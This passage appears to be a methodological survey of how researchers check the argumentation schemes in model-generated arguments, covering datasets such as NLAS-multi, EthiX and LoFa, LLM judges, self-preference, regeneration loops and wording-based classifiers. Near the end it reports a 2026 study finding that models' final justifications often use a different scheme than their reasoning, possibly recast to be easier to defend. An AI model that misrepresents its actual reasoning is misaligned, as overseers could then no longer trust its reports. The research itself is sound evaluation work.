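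The two arguments also invite different objections. Someone who rejects the contraception argument will look for a relevant difference between the cases. Someone who rejects the killing argument will probably say that an embryo isn't a human being in the sense the rule requires, or that the rule has exceptions. This matters for a study of moral robustness because a model that has learned to look for differences between cases may not have learned anything about questioning a classification.

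The argument omits the only premise that would make it an analogy, which is that ending a "developing human being" is like killing a "human being". The label is somewhat defensible because the two phrases differ slightly and a charitable reader could supply that premise.

The item could pass because the linguist saw the label "analogy" and a text laid out in the slots of an analogy, and had only to decide whether the text could count as one. Verbal classification was also among the 20 schemes, so a reader who hadn't seen the label would have had to choose between the two, and might well have chosen verbal classification. One item can't show how common such cases are, but it does show that a text can pass verification even when another scheme on the list fits it better.

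### Verification against blind identification

Verification and blind identification can give different results even when the reader makes no mistakes. Suppose a generator is asked for 100 analogies, and 80 of the texts fit only analogy, 15 fit analogy and verbal classification equally well, and 5 fit only verbal classification. Under verification, a perfect reader accepts 95. Under blind identification with one label per text, the same reader has to split the 15 ambiguous texts and labels about 87 or 88 texts "analogy" in total. The difference of seven or eight comes from the overlap between the schemes, not from generator or reader error.

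Real readers add a further problem, which is that they may go along with the label in front of them. Let m be the true share of arguments that match. If the reader accepts a share s of the matching arguments and a share f of the others, the pass rate v is

v = m·s + (1 − m)·f, so m = (v − f) / (s − f)

The English pass rate was 0.748. If every failure was a failure to match the requested scheme, and the linguists accepted every matching argument and a fifth of the mismatched ones, the true match rate would be (0.748 − 0.2) / 0.8, or about 0.69. The one-fifth figure is hypothetical, but a researcher can measure the actual share by including some arguments with deliberately wrong labels. Because an ad hominem labelled "analogy" is too easy to spot, the wrong labels should be plausible, such as "analogy" for an argument from verbal classification.

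Blind identification avoids this kind of suggestion only if the text doesn't reveal the scheme. The NLAS-multi arguments come with field names that do, such as "similarity premise", so the researcher has to remove them first.

The two checks work best when the reader first labels the text blind, then sees the intended label and says whether it also fits. A text that fails the blind check but passes verification probably belongs to overlapping schemes, while one that fails both clearly doesn't use the requested scheme.

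### Studies in which one person writes and another labels

Fallacy researchers have compared writers' intended labels with blind readers' labels in several ways, mostly using human writers. The purest example is Argotario, a game that Habernal and colleagues presented in 2017. One player writes a fallacy of a given type, and other players guess the type, so each text has an intended label and several blind ones. However, a writer who wants others to guess correctly has a reason to write an obvious example. Similarly, if a researcher kept only the generated arguments that blind readers identified correctly, her match rate would be excellent, but the arguments would be unusually easy to recognise.

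Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024) recruited 143 crowd workers to comment on 648 news articles, with a language model to help them draft and revise. The workers tried to write particular fallacies, such as slippery slope. The resulting dataset, *CoCoLoFa*, has 7,706 comments, including some without a fallacy. Experts checked the labels and rated them highly valid.

Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, point out that the CoCoLoFa experts found 12 of 237 comments to be "fallacy-like but valid". In these comments, the writer had been asked for a fallacy and had used the right pattern of reasoning, but had used it correctly. They match if the label refers only to the scheme, but not if it refers to a fallacy, which also requires the reasoning to be faulty. Match rates for fallacies and schemes are therefore not interchangeable.

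People also miss the request when asked for an argument without a fallacy. Two annotators coded 60 texts from Argotario's no-fallacy class for Singh and colleagues and found that 65% contained no argument. In CoCoLoFa's no-fallacy class, the figure was 1 in 30. The instructions and the writers evidently make a large difference to how well texts match the request, and poor matches are not unique to language models.

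In *SLURG*, Blanco, D'Souza and colleagues (2025) had DeepHermes-3-Mistral-24B write forum comments about the war in Ukraine. In the prompt, they listed the fallacies that each comment had to contain, from three broad classes (credibility, logic and emotion), and asked the model to tag the passages where they occurred. The four researchers then rated the comments for realism, whether the fallacy made sense, and whether the tag covered the right words. Comments from prompts that used 20% of the researchers' hand-labelled examples were rated best on average.

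These ratings are weak evidence of a match because the raters could see the tags. They had also struggled to agree when labelling 150 real comments. Three of the four raters had overlap scores above 0.69 with one another, where 1 means identical passages and labels, but the fourth scored only 0.51 to 0.53 with the others. These scores overstate agreement, because two people who both left a label unused were counted as agreeing perfectly on it.

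The model also did poorly at tagging fallacies in real comments, where its F1 against the human labels was at most 0.29 for exact passages and 0.39 with credit for partial overlap. Writing a fallacy on request may be easier for a model than finding one in someone else's comment, but these scores give little reason to trust its tags. In one sample output, it tags "the NATO apologists" as a credibility fallacy and a call to "start asking the real questions" as an emotional one. A reader who hadn't seen the tags would probably accept the first as name-calling, but the second hardly appeals to emotion.

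Generated texts can also have realised labels without intended ones. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), three experts independently labelled 200 outputs from the 2024 model Llama 3.1. They agreed closely on whether a text was propaganda (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83). They agreed fairly well on which texts used name-calling, fear appeals, loaded language and flag-waving, but less well on exaggeration and attempts to cast doubt. These results show which techniques people can recognise in generated text, but they don't provide a match rate, because the experts recorded which techniques appeared and not whether the model had used a requested one.

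The Moral Debater, which Alshomary and colleagues described in 2022, generates arguments meant to appeal to moral foundations, which are broad moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. Of these systems, it is the closest in subject matter to moral persuasion, but a moral foundation is neither a scheme nor a technique. Arguments from consequences and arguments from analogy can both appeal to care, so readers who correctly identify the foundation have not confirmed the scheme, which needs a separate check.

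### Generators from 2025

Newer models write more fluently, but their text can still be mislabelled. For *MisSynth*, Poliakov and Shvai (2025) used GPT-5 to write 901 fallacious premises about health research, to train other models to classify fallacies. The prompt contained a list of nine classes and instructions to return each fallacy with its class. GPT-5 chose each class itself, so the label is its own description of what it wrote, and there is no requested class to compare it with. Poliakov and Shvai state that no medical expert or health professional reviewed the data.

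Poliakov and Shvai have indirect evidence for the quality of their 901 generated items. Training Llama 3.1 8B on these items and some related examples raised its F1 from 0.334 to 0.711 on a human-labelled test set. In an earlier trial with another generator, they replaced the synthetic text with filler and kept the answers. The model trained on this filler did slightly worse than an untrained one, so the content of the examples mattered.

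Labels that were mostly wrong are very unlikely to have produced such gains. But a model can improve despite a fair number of wrong labels, and an average gain can hide a class with many of them. Training Llama 2 13B on the same data raised its F1 for eight of the nine classes but lowered it for false equivalence, from 0.614 to 0.479. Mislabelled examples of false equivalence would explain the fall, but so would several other things, and someone would have to read the examples to find out whether they were mislabelled.

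Singh and colleagues had people read their examples, and report the best figures for a generator from 2025. They wanted arguments that use the same scheme as a known fallacy but use it correctly, such as an appeal to a real climatologist instead of a talk-show host. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the arguments in the style of online comments, from prompts that stated the scheme and the critical question to answer. Of the 783 arguments based on CoCoLoFa, a second model rejected 124 for drifting from the scheme and 4 for changing the conclusion, leaving 655.

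Three annotators who had not worked on the study then judged 72 arguments that had passed the filter, 56 based on CoCoLoFa and 16 on Reddit comments. They confirmed 67 (93.1%), though with a sample of this size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 97%. Rare failures would again have lowered kappa, so the researchers measured agreement with AC1, which was 0.69.

The 93% figure covers only arguments that passed the filter, which had already removed those that looked worst, so it is not the rate at which Gemini follows a scheme. For CoCoLoFa, 84% of the arguments passed the filter, and people confirmed 53 of the 56 they saw. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about 79% of the original arguments would have passed both checks. This is close to the 74.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo in English, even though Gemini had the harder task of writing natural comments without labelled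 slots that were also *good* instances of the scheme. The filter may also have rejected arguments that people would have accepted.

The annotators saw the target scheme, so they were again verifying it. The researchers planted eight known fallacies to check whether the three annotators were paying attention, and they caught seven, seven and six of them. This suggests the annotators could spot bad reasoning, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a good argument labelled with the wrong scheme.

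For comparison, Singh and colleagues also had Gemini write sound arguments on the same topics with a different scheme. The filter for these checked that the scheme had changed but not that the argument answered its critical question. A separate panel confirmed only 31 of 40 (77.5%), and most of the failures involved appeal to nature and false dilemma. The lighter filtering and the different panel may each explain part of the gap between 93.1% and 77.5%.

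In a test similar to blind identification, a classifier trained on CoCoLoFa's fallacy types also labelled the comparison arguments without being given the scheme requested from Gemini. Its label matched the requested scheme 85.9% of the time. The match rate was highest for appeal to nature, at 94.0%, although this was one of the two schemes in which the human panel found the most faults. Both results can be correct, because the panel judged whether the arguments were sound, and an argument can clearly be an appeal to nature and still be a bad one. The classifier may also have been reacting to the word "natural", in which case the 94.0% would be a poor guide to the arguments' reasoning.

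None of these studies reports a match rate for a generator released in 2026, or a match rate based on people identifying the schemes in a current model's moral arguments without knowing which scheme had been requested.

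## Can a language model judge which scheme an argument uses?

Reading thousands of generated arguments by hand is slow, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. Some ask it to label a finished set, and others use it to filter out arguments that don't fit the requested scheme. A filter must recognise clear examples of the scheme and also reject texts that resemble the scheme without using it.

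### Seven models on human-written and generated arguments

In 2025, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues gave seven models an argument and its debate topic and asked them to choose one scheme from a list. They used the 686 human-written arguments in EthiX, their Kialo dataset, and 394 generated English arguments from NLAS-multi. They merged EthiX's labels for positive and negative consequences, which left seven schemes. The generated arguments covered the four schemes that the two datasets share: example, cause to effect, expert opinion and analogy.

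The researchers tried four kinds of prompt: a plain instruction, a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, an instruction with Walton's formal definitions, and an instruction with informal descriptions written by ChatGPT. They ran each kind with no worked examples and with two per scheme, making eight prompts. The table gives each model's best macro F1 across the eight. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each scheme, so a rare scheme counts as much as a common one.

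| Model | EthiX, seven schemes | EthiX, four shared schemes | NLAS-multi, the same four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Grok-2 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.79 |

These figures slightly overstate the models' performance, since each is the best of eight results on the same arguments. All come from models released in 2023 and 2024.

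Claude's labels matched EthiX's for 65% of the arguments (a score of 0.65). This is better than it looks, because EthiX's labels are themselves uncertain. Even a perfect judge would match only about 76% of them, according to the earlier rough estimate for EthiX's human readers. Still, Claude barely beat ERNIE, an older and much smaller language model that scored 0.63 after training on EthiX.

The near-perfect scores on NLAS-multi are less impressive than they look, because the generated texts follow their templates closely and often contain words from the scheme's name, which makes them easy to classify. The test also included only arguments that had passed the linguists' check, so a judge could score 1.00 and still be useless as a filter. The 504 English arguments by GPT-3.5-turbo that the linguists rejected would make a much better test of filtering.

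These texts included the abortion "analogy" from the previous section, which fits verbal classification better. Verbal classification wasn't one of the four options, so a model that got every item "right" must have labelled it an analogy. The choice of options therefore affects which mislabelled arguments the check can catch, and a researcher should include the schemes that people or models are most likely to confuse with the requested one.

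### Which schemes the judges confused

Judges made the most errors on argument from cause to effect. They often labelled it as argument from consequences or argument from example, probably because many schemes involve a causal claim. The human readers of EthiX also had trouble with this scheme.

On EthiX, expert opinion was the second most frequent source of errors. In a debate about whether people have a right not to wear a mask in public during the pandemic, one participant wrote, "Masks reduce Covid transmission according to WHO." The sentence cites an authority, but the fact it reports is also a good consequence of wearing masks. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues suggest that judges picked up on this argument from consequences. A researcher who holds out expert opinion should therefore expect a judge to miss some of these arguments, especially when the expert is talking about outcomes.

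The judge made few errors on the generated texts, and in those it often confused example with analogy. Human annotators of EthiX had also confused the two, so a human checking the judge's labels may not catch this mistake.

### Which prompts helped

Worked examples helped the larger models most. On EthiX, adding examples to the plain instruction raised Gemini's score from 0.45 to 0.56 and GPT-4's from 0.45 to 0.55.

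Step-by-step reasoning usually made little difference, but it lowered Claude's score from 0.56 to 0.50 without examples and from 0.61 to 0.56 with them. Its effect on the small models was erratic. On NLAS-multi, it lowered Llama's score from 0.45 to 0.32 without examples and raised it from 0.47 to 0.79 with them. Writing the steps of the Argument Scheme Key into the prompt brought no meaningful improvement.

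Claude's best score was 0.65, with ChatGPT's informal descriptions of the schemes; with Walton's definitions it scored 0.60. But some of ChatGPT's descriptions change the scheme. In Walton's template, argument from alternatives works by elimination: either X or Y is the case, X plausibly isn't, so Y plausibly is. ChatGPT described it as presenting several options and arguing for one on certain criteria. An argument that hospice care is kinder than euthanasia fits that description without eliminating either option. Researchers who let a model write the descriptions should check them against their own definitions, because the judge may otherwise be accurately identifying a different scheme.

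Claude's best score on the enthymemes in EthiX, which are arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated, was only slightly lower than on the whole dataset (0.62 against 0.65). Most of these arguments left out only the conclusion, which the judge could usually infer from the debate topic in the prompt. Researchers should therefore give the judge the debate topic along with the argument.

### Following a decision tree

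A judge that names a scheme in one step gives no indication of where it went wrong. Heinrich, Al-Khatib and Stein (2025), in *Multi-Class versus Means-End*, instead had GPT-4o-mini answer questions from the Argument Scheme Key one at a time. They cut the Key down to the three questions needed to separate four schemes:

1. Is the conclusion about a course of action? If so, the scheme is consequences.
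2. If not, does the argument explicitly mention values? If so, the scheme is values.
3. If not, does the argument rely on a causal relation? If so, the scheme is cause to effect, and otherwise it is example.

When the model followed the tree instead of choosing directly from a list, macro F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.44 on EthiX and from 0.44 to 0.33 on the Clinton–Trump debate.

Like human readers using the Key, a model can accumulate errors, because later answers can't correct an earlier wrong one. If a model answers each question correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it finds the right scheme 80% of the time when that takes one question, but only 51% of the time when it takes three.

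In this experiment, though, most of the loss on EthiX came from the first question. The test used only 10 arguments per scheme from each dataset, so the counts are easy to recover:

| Scheme | Questions needed | Correct from a list | Correct with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 1 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Values | 2 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Cause to effect | 3 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Example | 3 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
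| All four | | 26 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

The model did worst on argument from consequences, the scheme with the shortest path through the Key. For seven of the ten arguments, it answered no when asked whether the conclusion was about a course of action, probably because EthiX arguments often leave the conclusion unstated. A person using the Key fills in the missing conclusion before answering this question, but a model may need an explicit instruction to do so.

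With 40 arguments, the 95% intervals are roughly 50% to 78% for the list and 31% to 60% for the tree. The drop is probably real, since both methods were tested on the same arguments, but its size is very uncertain. Heinrich and colleagues also trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to answer the same questions. Its macro F1 on EthiX was 0.68 with the tree and 0.72 without it, so a tree need not lower performance much if the model has been trained to answer its questions.

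The tree did at least show which question failed. A researcher could choose each argument's label from a list, then use the tree's questions to investigate the arguments judges disagree on.

### When two models agree

*LLMs as annotators of argumentation* (Lindahl, 2025) gives some reason for caution about relying on agreement between two judges when there are no human labels. Lindahl had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet find and label arguments in the 30 Swedish editorials that two linguistics students had labelled for the 2019 study. Each model received descriptions of the same 30 schemes.

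The models agreed with each other more than the students did on which words were part of an argument, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.26 against 0.15. There is much less evidence on schemes. All four annotators marked the same conclusion in 25 cases, and they also shared a premise in only six of those. Lindahl reports that in those six, the models often agreed on the scheme and the students more often disagreed. She gives no counts, and six arguments are too few for a reliable estimate.

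Even a high rate of agreement wouldn't show that the labels were right. Suppose 60 of 100 arguments are from consequences and 40 are from values, and two judges label all 100 as arguments from consequences. They agree on every argument but are right about only 60. Two human readers who are each right 80% of the time, and who make their mistakes independently, are more accurate than the judges but agree on only 68% of the arguments.

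Language models are likely to share mistakes because they learn from much of the same text and probably pick up the same associations between words and schemes. In Lindahl's data, argument from consequences was the most common label for both models, at 31% of GPT-4o's labels and 23% of Claude's. The editorials could contain many such arguments, since it was also the students' second most common label, but it could equally be a default label for both models.

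Models from different companies don't always make the same mistakes. GPT-4o's second most common label was argument from example, which neither student used. One editorial said that the individual voter is sovereign on election day and that this is the foundation of democracy. GPT-4o took the first statement as a premise for the second and labelled the argument "popular opinion". Claude reversed the premise and conclusion and labelled it "position to know". Neither label seems right, because the passage doesn't appeal to what most people think or to a well-placed source. Disagreement between judges helps find doubtful arguments like this one, but comparing their labels can't reveal errors they share.

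### Regenerating until the judge accepts

In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) relied much more heavily on a judge. Their benchmark, LoFa, tests whether models abandon correct answers to factual questions when someone uses a fallacy to argue against those answers. For each of 1,952 questions, they requested one argument for each of ten fallacies, such as straw man, slippery slope and appeal to authority. A judge checked every argument, and the generator retried each rejected one until the judge accepted it. The finished dataset has 19,492 of the 19,520 possible arguments.

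Shen and colleagues justify this filter by reporting that the judge was over 95% consistent with a panel of five experts. They don't report how many arguments the panel read, how many of those failed, or kappa. The number of failures matters most, because if 96 of 100 arguments were good, a judge that accepted everything would agree with the panel 96% of the time. Even catching every failure would prove little if there were only a few. With five bad arguments, a judge that misses 45% of them on average would still have about a 5% chance of catching all five.

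The judge and the panel also had different tasks. The judge had to pick the best-fitting fallacy from the ten without being shown which one the generator was meant to use. The experts saw the intended fallacy and marked the argument pass or fail, and they could fail it for being irrelevant or unconvincing as well as for using the wrong fallacy. Shen and colleagues don't explain how they turned these two kinds of answer into one consistency figure.

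Some texts reveal their labels, which weakens the blind identification that should have been a strength of the design. One sample opens with a statement that it will use "Appeal to Authority", and another describes its own reasoning as circular. The judge also had no "none of these" option, so it had to assign one of the ten fallacies even to a text that used none of them.

Repeating the request creates a separate problem. If m, s and f are again the match rate and the shares of matching and mismatched texts that pass, the share of accepted texts that match is

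m·s / (m·s + (1 − m)·f)

With s at 0.95 and f at 0.2, this share is 98% for a request that the generator gets right 90% of the time, but only 35% for one that it gets right 10% of the time. If the researcher discards rejected texts, she loses most of the hard requests. If she regenerates until the judge accepts, every hard request eventually gets a text, but usually one that the judge wrongly accepted.

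The next table applies these made-up rates to 100 requests, 80 of them easy (90% right per attempt) and 20 hard (10% right).

| | Accepted texts | Mislabelled among them |
|---|---|---|
| Discard rejected texts | 75.5 | 5.2 (7%) |
| Regenerate until accepted | 100 | 14.9 (15%) |

Regeneration doubles the share of wrong labels here, even though the generator and judge are the same in both rows. This happens only when some requests are harder than others. NLAS-multi showed that some schemes fail far more often than others, so the wrong labels will probably be concentrated in the difficult families. The finished dataset doesn't show this, because every text in it has passed the judge. The problem may be worse if the generator is given the judge's objections, since it can then revise the text to pass without using the scheme.

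A researcher can limit the damage by setting a maximum number of attempts, leaving a request unfilled if no text is accepted by then, and recording how many attempts each accepted text took. The texts that took the most attempts are most worth checking by hand.

LoFa's sample texts show what a filter can let through. They all argue that oxygen isn't the most abundant element in the Earth's crust. Part of the "straw man" text concedes that oxygen makes up 46% of the crust by weight, calls this misleading, and proposes to measure "structural importance" instead. Part of the "equivocation" text calls weight "a flawed metric" and proposes to measure usefulness. Both passages change what "abundant" means, and the one labelled "straw man" doesn't distort the opposing view. Other parts of the two texts fit their labels better, and one example can't show how common such overlap is. But Llama 3.1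 405B was least resistant to straw man and equivocation, and if many texts overlap like these, the two results partly measure the same weakness.

### When generator and judge are related

LoFa used one model, DeepSeek-R1, to invent false facts supporting the wrong answer, write the arguments and judge them. The judgements may therefore be affected by self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own output or that of a related model.

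Self-preference could affect labels in two ways. A judge may be more lenient towards text in a familiar style. It may also confuse schemes in the same way as the generator, which is probably worse for checking labels. If a model treats any argument that applies a rule to a case as an analogy, it will write such arguments when asked for analogies and then label them "analogy" when judging them. Starting a new conversation or hiding the intended label won't fix this, because the model would still confuse the schemes in both tasks.

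The available evidence from 2025 and 2026 is indirect and does not clearly show that judges favour output from their own model family. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 generated the NLAS-multi arguments, so GPT judges would have scored highest if they recognised their own family's output more easily. With the plain instruction and no examples, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 0.98, and GPT-4 and Gemini both scored 0.94. But scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a difference, and the linguists had already removed the texts on which leniency would matter.

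In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 score how well nine models, including these two, defended their moral verdicts. Claude's own defences had the highest failure rate of the nine, at 54.8%, and GPT-5.4 failed them for insufficient support about as often as Claude did, so Claude doesn't seem to have been lenient with itself. However, in 29% of Claude's cases, the two judges disagreed about whether the defence had failed at least one criterion, so they differed on many individual answers despite similar averages. They were also judging quality, and a model that is strict about its own reasoning could still mislabel the scheme it used.

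None of these studies tested the risk directly by comparing how often a judge accepts mislabelled arguments from its own model family and from other families. Until someone does, it is sensible to assume the risk is real and take three precautions.

One precaution is to choose a judge from a different model family than the generator. This removes the most obvious source of shared errors, though models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. If a third model is being tested for robustness, the judge should preferably be unrelated to that model too.

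Another method is blind identification, in which the model picks the scheme from a list without seeing the label. The list includes the requested scheme, the schemes most similar to it, and a "none of these" option. As with human readers, the researcher first has to remove anything that reveals the label, including announcements like the one in LoFa.

The third is to plant decoys, which are texts whose correct labels the researcher already knows. Some carry a wrong label, which the judge should reject. For example, she could take the earlier cause-to-effect argument that a bill widening access to a procedure will increase its use, and label it "argument from consequences". The confusions described above suggest other decoys, such as an argument from example labelled as an analogy, or an argument from consequences that mentions a doctor in passing and is labelled as expert opinion.

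Good decoys resemble the real arguments in topic, length and style, and preferably come from the same generator, because the judge may otherwise reject them for looking out of place. Several blind human readers should agree on their labels. The set should also include correctly labelled texts, since a judge that rejects everything would catch every decoy. If a judge accepts 12 of 60 decoys, its f is about 0.2, and researchers can use this estimate to correct the measured match rate. They should also report results for each pair of schemes, because a judge that never confuses ad hominem with analogy may often confuse example with analogy.

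### Scheme labels in a 2026 study of moral reasoning

In a September 2026 study by Henselmans and colleagues, the judge's scheme labels determined which critical questions the models had to answer, so a wrong label could lead to the wrong questions. The researchers gave the nine models 200 difficult moral dilemmas and separated each model's reasoning before its verdict from the justification it then presented. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, named the most prominent scheme in each text, choosing from 13 schemes or, if none fitted, from about 45 others. It then adapted that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma and put them to the model under test.

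The researchers validated the scores for the answers but report no validation of the scheme labels. The two judges agreed in 89.6% of 3,389 cases on whether a defence had failed on any criterion, and people reviewed the other 352. Since about 18% of the scored defences failed, the judges' agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.65. The human review covered only disagreements, so it couldn't catch cases in which both judges were wrong. Claude was the only judge of the scheme labels, and the researchers report no human check or repeated labelling of the same texts.

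One of the main findings concerns whether models present the same argument they reasoned with, and Henselmans and colleagues conclude that they often don't. For the eight models whose reasoning was readable, the scheme of the justification differed from that of the reasoning in 20.5% to 42% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Without repeated labelling, nobody can tell how much of this difference is noise. If Claude gives different labels to two texts with the same scheme 15% of the time, a model that never changed its argument would still appear to do so in 15% of dilemmas.

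Value-based practical reasoning fell from about 72% of labels in the models' reasoning to 67% in their justifications, while argument from consequences rose from about 8% to 16%. The researchers suggest that models recast their reasoning in terms that are easier to defend to a reader. Besides random noise, a difference in length could also explain the shift. Most models' reasoning was 1.5 to 5 times as long as their justification. A short justification may leave the relevant value unstated, and a judge may then label the same argument as one from consequences. Human readers who labelled a sample of both texts, without knowing which was which, could help to separate these explanations.

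None of these studies compares a 2026 model's scheme labels with human ones. The only 2026 models they used as judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the comparison between those two models tested how they scored defences. A newer model may well beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.65 on EthiX, but a researcher who uses one as a judge still has to measure its accuracy on her own arguments.

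## Are generated arguments recognised by their reasoning or by their wording?

Prompted judges named the schemes of NLAS-multi's generated arguments almost perfectly but did much worse on people's arguments. A smaller model can match them on NLAS-multi after training. Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on 80% of the 1,893 valid English arguments and tested it on 10%, about 190 arguments. It chose among the 20 schemes with an average macro F1 of 99.3 out of 100 over three runs, which amounts to one or two mistakes per run.

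The model then scored a macro F1 of 99.6 on topics that were absent from its training data. This test was easier than it sounds, because NLAS-multi combines nearly every topic with every scheme, so knowing that an argument is about euthanasia gives almost no clue to its scheme. The new split kept each test argument's opposite-stance counterpart out of the training data, but the training and test texts still came from the same templates.

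The classifier may have got these scores because the arguments are such clear instances of their schemes that anyone who knows the schemes would label them correctly, or because it learned to spot phrases from the templates, such as "is an expert in". The template for position to know contains the phrase "is in position to know", without the usual "a", and in the printed argument about euthanasia, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote that medical professionals "are in position to know". A classifier that had learned only the words "in position to know" could label that argument correctly.

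Both explanations could be true, since an argument that states all its premises has to use some of the scheme's vocabulary. Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues say that differences in wording between the schemes make the task easier, and that their scores apply to complete arguments in this corpus. If a classifier used as a checker relies on phrases, it will reject a good appeal to expertise that uses unfamiliar words and accept a text that mentions experts for some other reason.

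### From textbook arguments to *Question Time*

Ruiz-Dolz, Kikteva and Lawrence (2025), in *Mining Complex Patterns of Argumentative Reasoning in Natural Language Dialogue*, tested whether training on NLAS-multi helps a model label real debate. They took 891 arguments from five 2021 episodes of *Question Time*, the BBC's political debate programme, chosen to avoid topics in NLAS-multi. Two of the researchers labelled the arguments. Only 441 received one of 24 schemes, and these make up the QT-Schemes corpus. Cohen's kappa between the two annotators, measured on 12% of the data, was 0.39.

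One labelled argument, from *Question Time*, shows how far real debate can be from a template. It is labelled as argument from waste, whose premises are that stopping now would waste all previous efforts and that this would be bad. The speaker said that "we need to make sure that we embed the successes", so there is still work to do. Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues infer from the word "embed" that the successes could be lost. That is a fair reading, but the speaker also has a goal and says what it requires, which fits practical reasoning at least as well.

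The researchers trained RoBERTa on two versions of the English NLAS-multi arguments. One version kept each argument whole. For the other, they split every argument into its premises and conclusion and used each incomplete combination as a separate text, for a total of 23,471 texts. They also trained copies of both models further on four of the *Question Time* episodes. They tested these models and several prompted ones on the fifth episode, which has about 100 labelled arguments. The table gives macro F1 out of 100, first for single schemes and then for eight broad groups of schemes.

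| Model | Schemes | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on complete textbook arguments | 1.0 | 31.7 |
| RoBERTa, trained on incomplete textbook arguments | 3.1 | 49.7 |
| RoBERTa, complete arguments, then real debate | 8.0 | 49.3 |
| RoBERTa, incomplete arguments, then real debate | 9.0 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted without examples | 18.7 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted with textbook examples | 29.4 | 23.8 |
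| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted with debate examples | 22.3 | 31.8 |

The model's macro F1 fell from 99.3 to 1.0. Its average recall was 4.5%, about what it would get by giving every argument the same label, since 22 schemes appear in the test episode. Part of the fall was unavoidable, because 17 test arguments, including 15 from practical reasoning, belong to schemes missing from NLAS-multi, and the experts' low agreement means that some of the reference labels are doubtful. But Llama 3.3 scored 29.4 on the same arguments, so the labels aren't pure noise.

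Training on incomplete arguments raised the score for groups by 18 points. This suggests that the earlier model had depended on every part of the template being present. But the new model was also trained on about 12 times as many texts, with the same number of passes through them, so some of the gain may have come from longer training. A fair comparison would give both models the same number of training steps.

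Further training on real debate added another 12.6 points to the better RoBERTa model. Some of this gain probably came from learning which labels are common on *Question Time*. Two of the eight groups account for 61% of QT-Schemes, and these were the groups in which the model improved. The model also put most of the arguments it mislabelled into one of these two groups, "discovery", which includes argument to the best explanation.

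The prompted models did better than RoBERTa on single schemes and worse on groups. Two smaller models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, scored at most 14.4 on schemes and 28.1 on groups. Llama 3.3 was asked to give a short explanation of each label. Even when the label was correct, the explanation sometimes quoted the wrong part of the argument or was so general that it would have fitted any instance of the scheme.

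The scores for single schemes are very unstable because 13 of the 22 schemes in the test episode have only one or two arguments. Classifying the only argument from analogy correctly can add about 4.5 points to macro F1. The seven-point difference between textbook and debate examples for Llama 3.3 could therefore come from two arguments. All the prompted models date from 2024, and a current model might do much better.

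The mistakes give some support to the wording explanation. The RoBERTa model trained on incomplete arguments used the labels "position to know" and "ad hominem" too often. Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues suspect that it reacted to the names of people and organisations, and to a generally negative tone. This would fit evidence, cited in *Classifying Argumentative Relations Using Logical Mechanisms and Argumentation Schemes* (Jo, Bang and colleagues, 2021), that trained models rely too heavily on connectives, negating words and sentiment. But nobody tested whether removing the names from the *Question Time* arguments would change the labels.

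### Tests that could separate the explanations

The fall in scores on real debate does not show whether the classifier relies on reasoning or wording, because real debate differs from NLAS-multi in several ways at once. It is less explicit, covers other subjects, and uses some schemes far more than others. A better test is to change one feature of the same arguments and measure the effect on the classifier.

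| Change | If the score falls | If the score holds |
|---|---|---|
| Mask words from the scheme's name and template | The classifier needed those words | Other wording, or the reasoning, is enough |
| Paraphrase without the template's phrases | The classifier relied on the phrases | It recognises the scheme in more than one wording |
| Delete a premise | It needed that premise or the words in it | The rest of the text is enough |
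| Show one sentence alone | It needed to see more of the argument | It can label the text without following the inference |
| Change the generator | It learned habits of the first generator | The cues it uses are common to both generators |

A fall in the classifier's accuracy is hard to interpret without human readers. Masking "expert" in "Dr Lee is an expert in palliative care" also removes part of the argument's reasoning. Readers who haven't seen the intended labels should therefore label the altered texts too. If they still recognise the scheme and the classifier doesn't, the classifier was relying on the missing words. If the readers also fail, the change has damaged the argument.

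Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, ran a related deletion test on the simpler task of telling arguments from other sentences. They removed function words, connectives and punctuation from 17 datasets, which cut about half the words in each sentence. For example, "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". The deletions lowered the average scores of BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of BERT by at most two points when the models were trained on one dataset and tested on another. The models' predictions evidently depended on the remaining content words, which mostly concern the topic.

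The results were very different for one dataset, whose creators had chosen arguments by looking for "so", "if", "but", "first" and "I agree that". The best score on it had been 96 out of 100, but after the deletion the four models in the study scored between 51 and 59, close to guessing. A classifier can therefore score almost perfectly by detecting the words used to make the labels. For NLAS-multi, the words to remove are mostly content words such as "expert", "similar" and "wasted", so deleting "because" and "therefore" would prove little.

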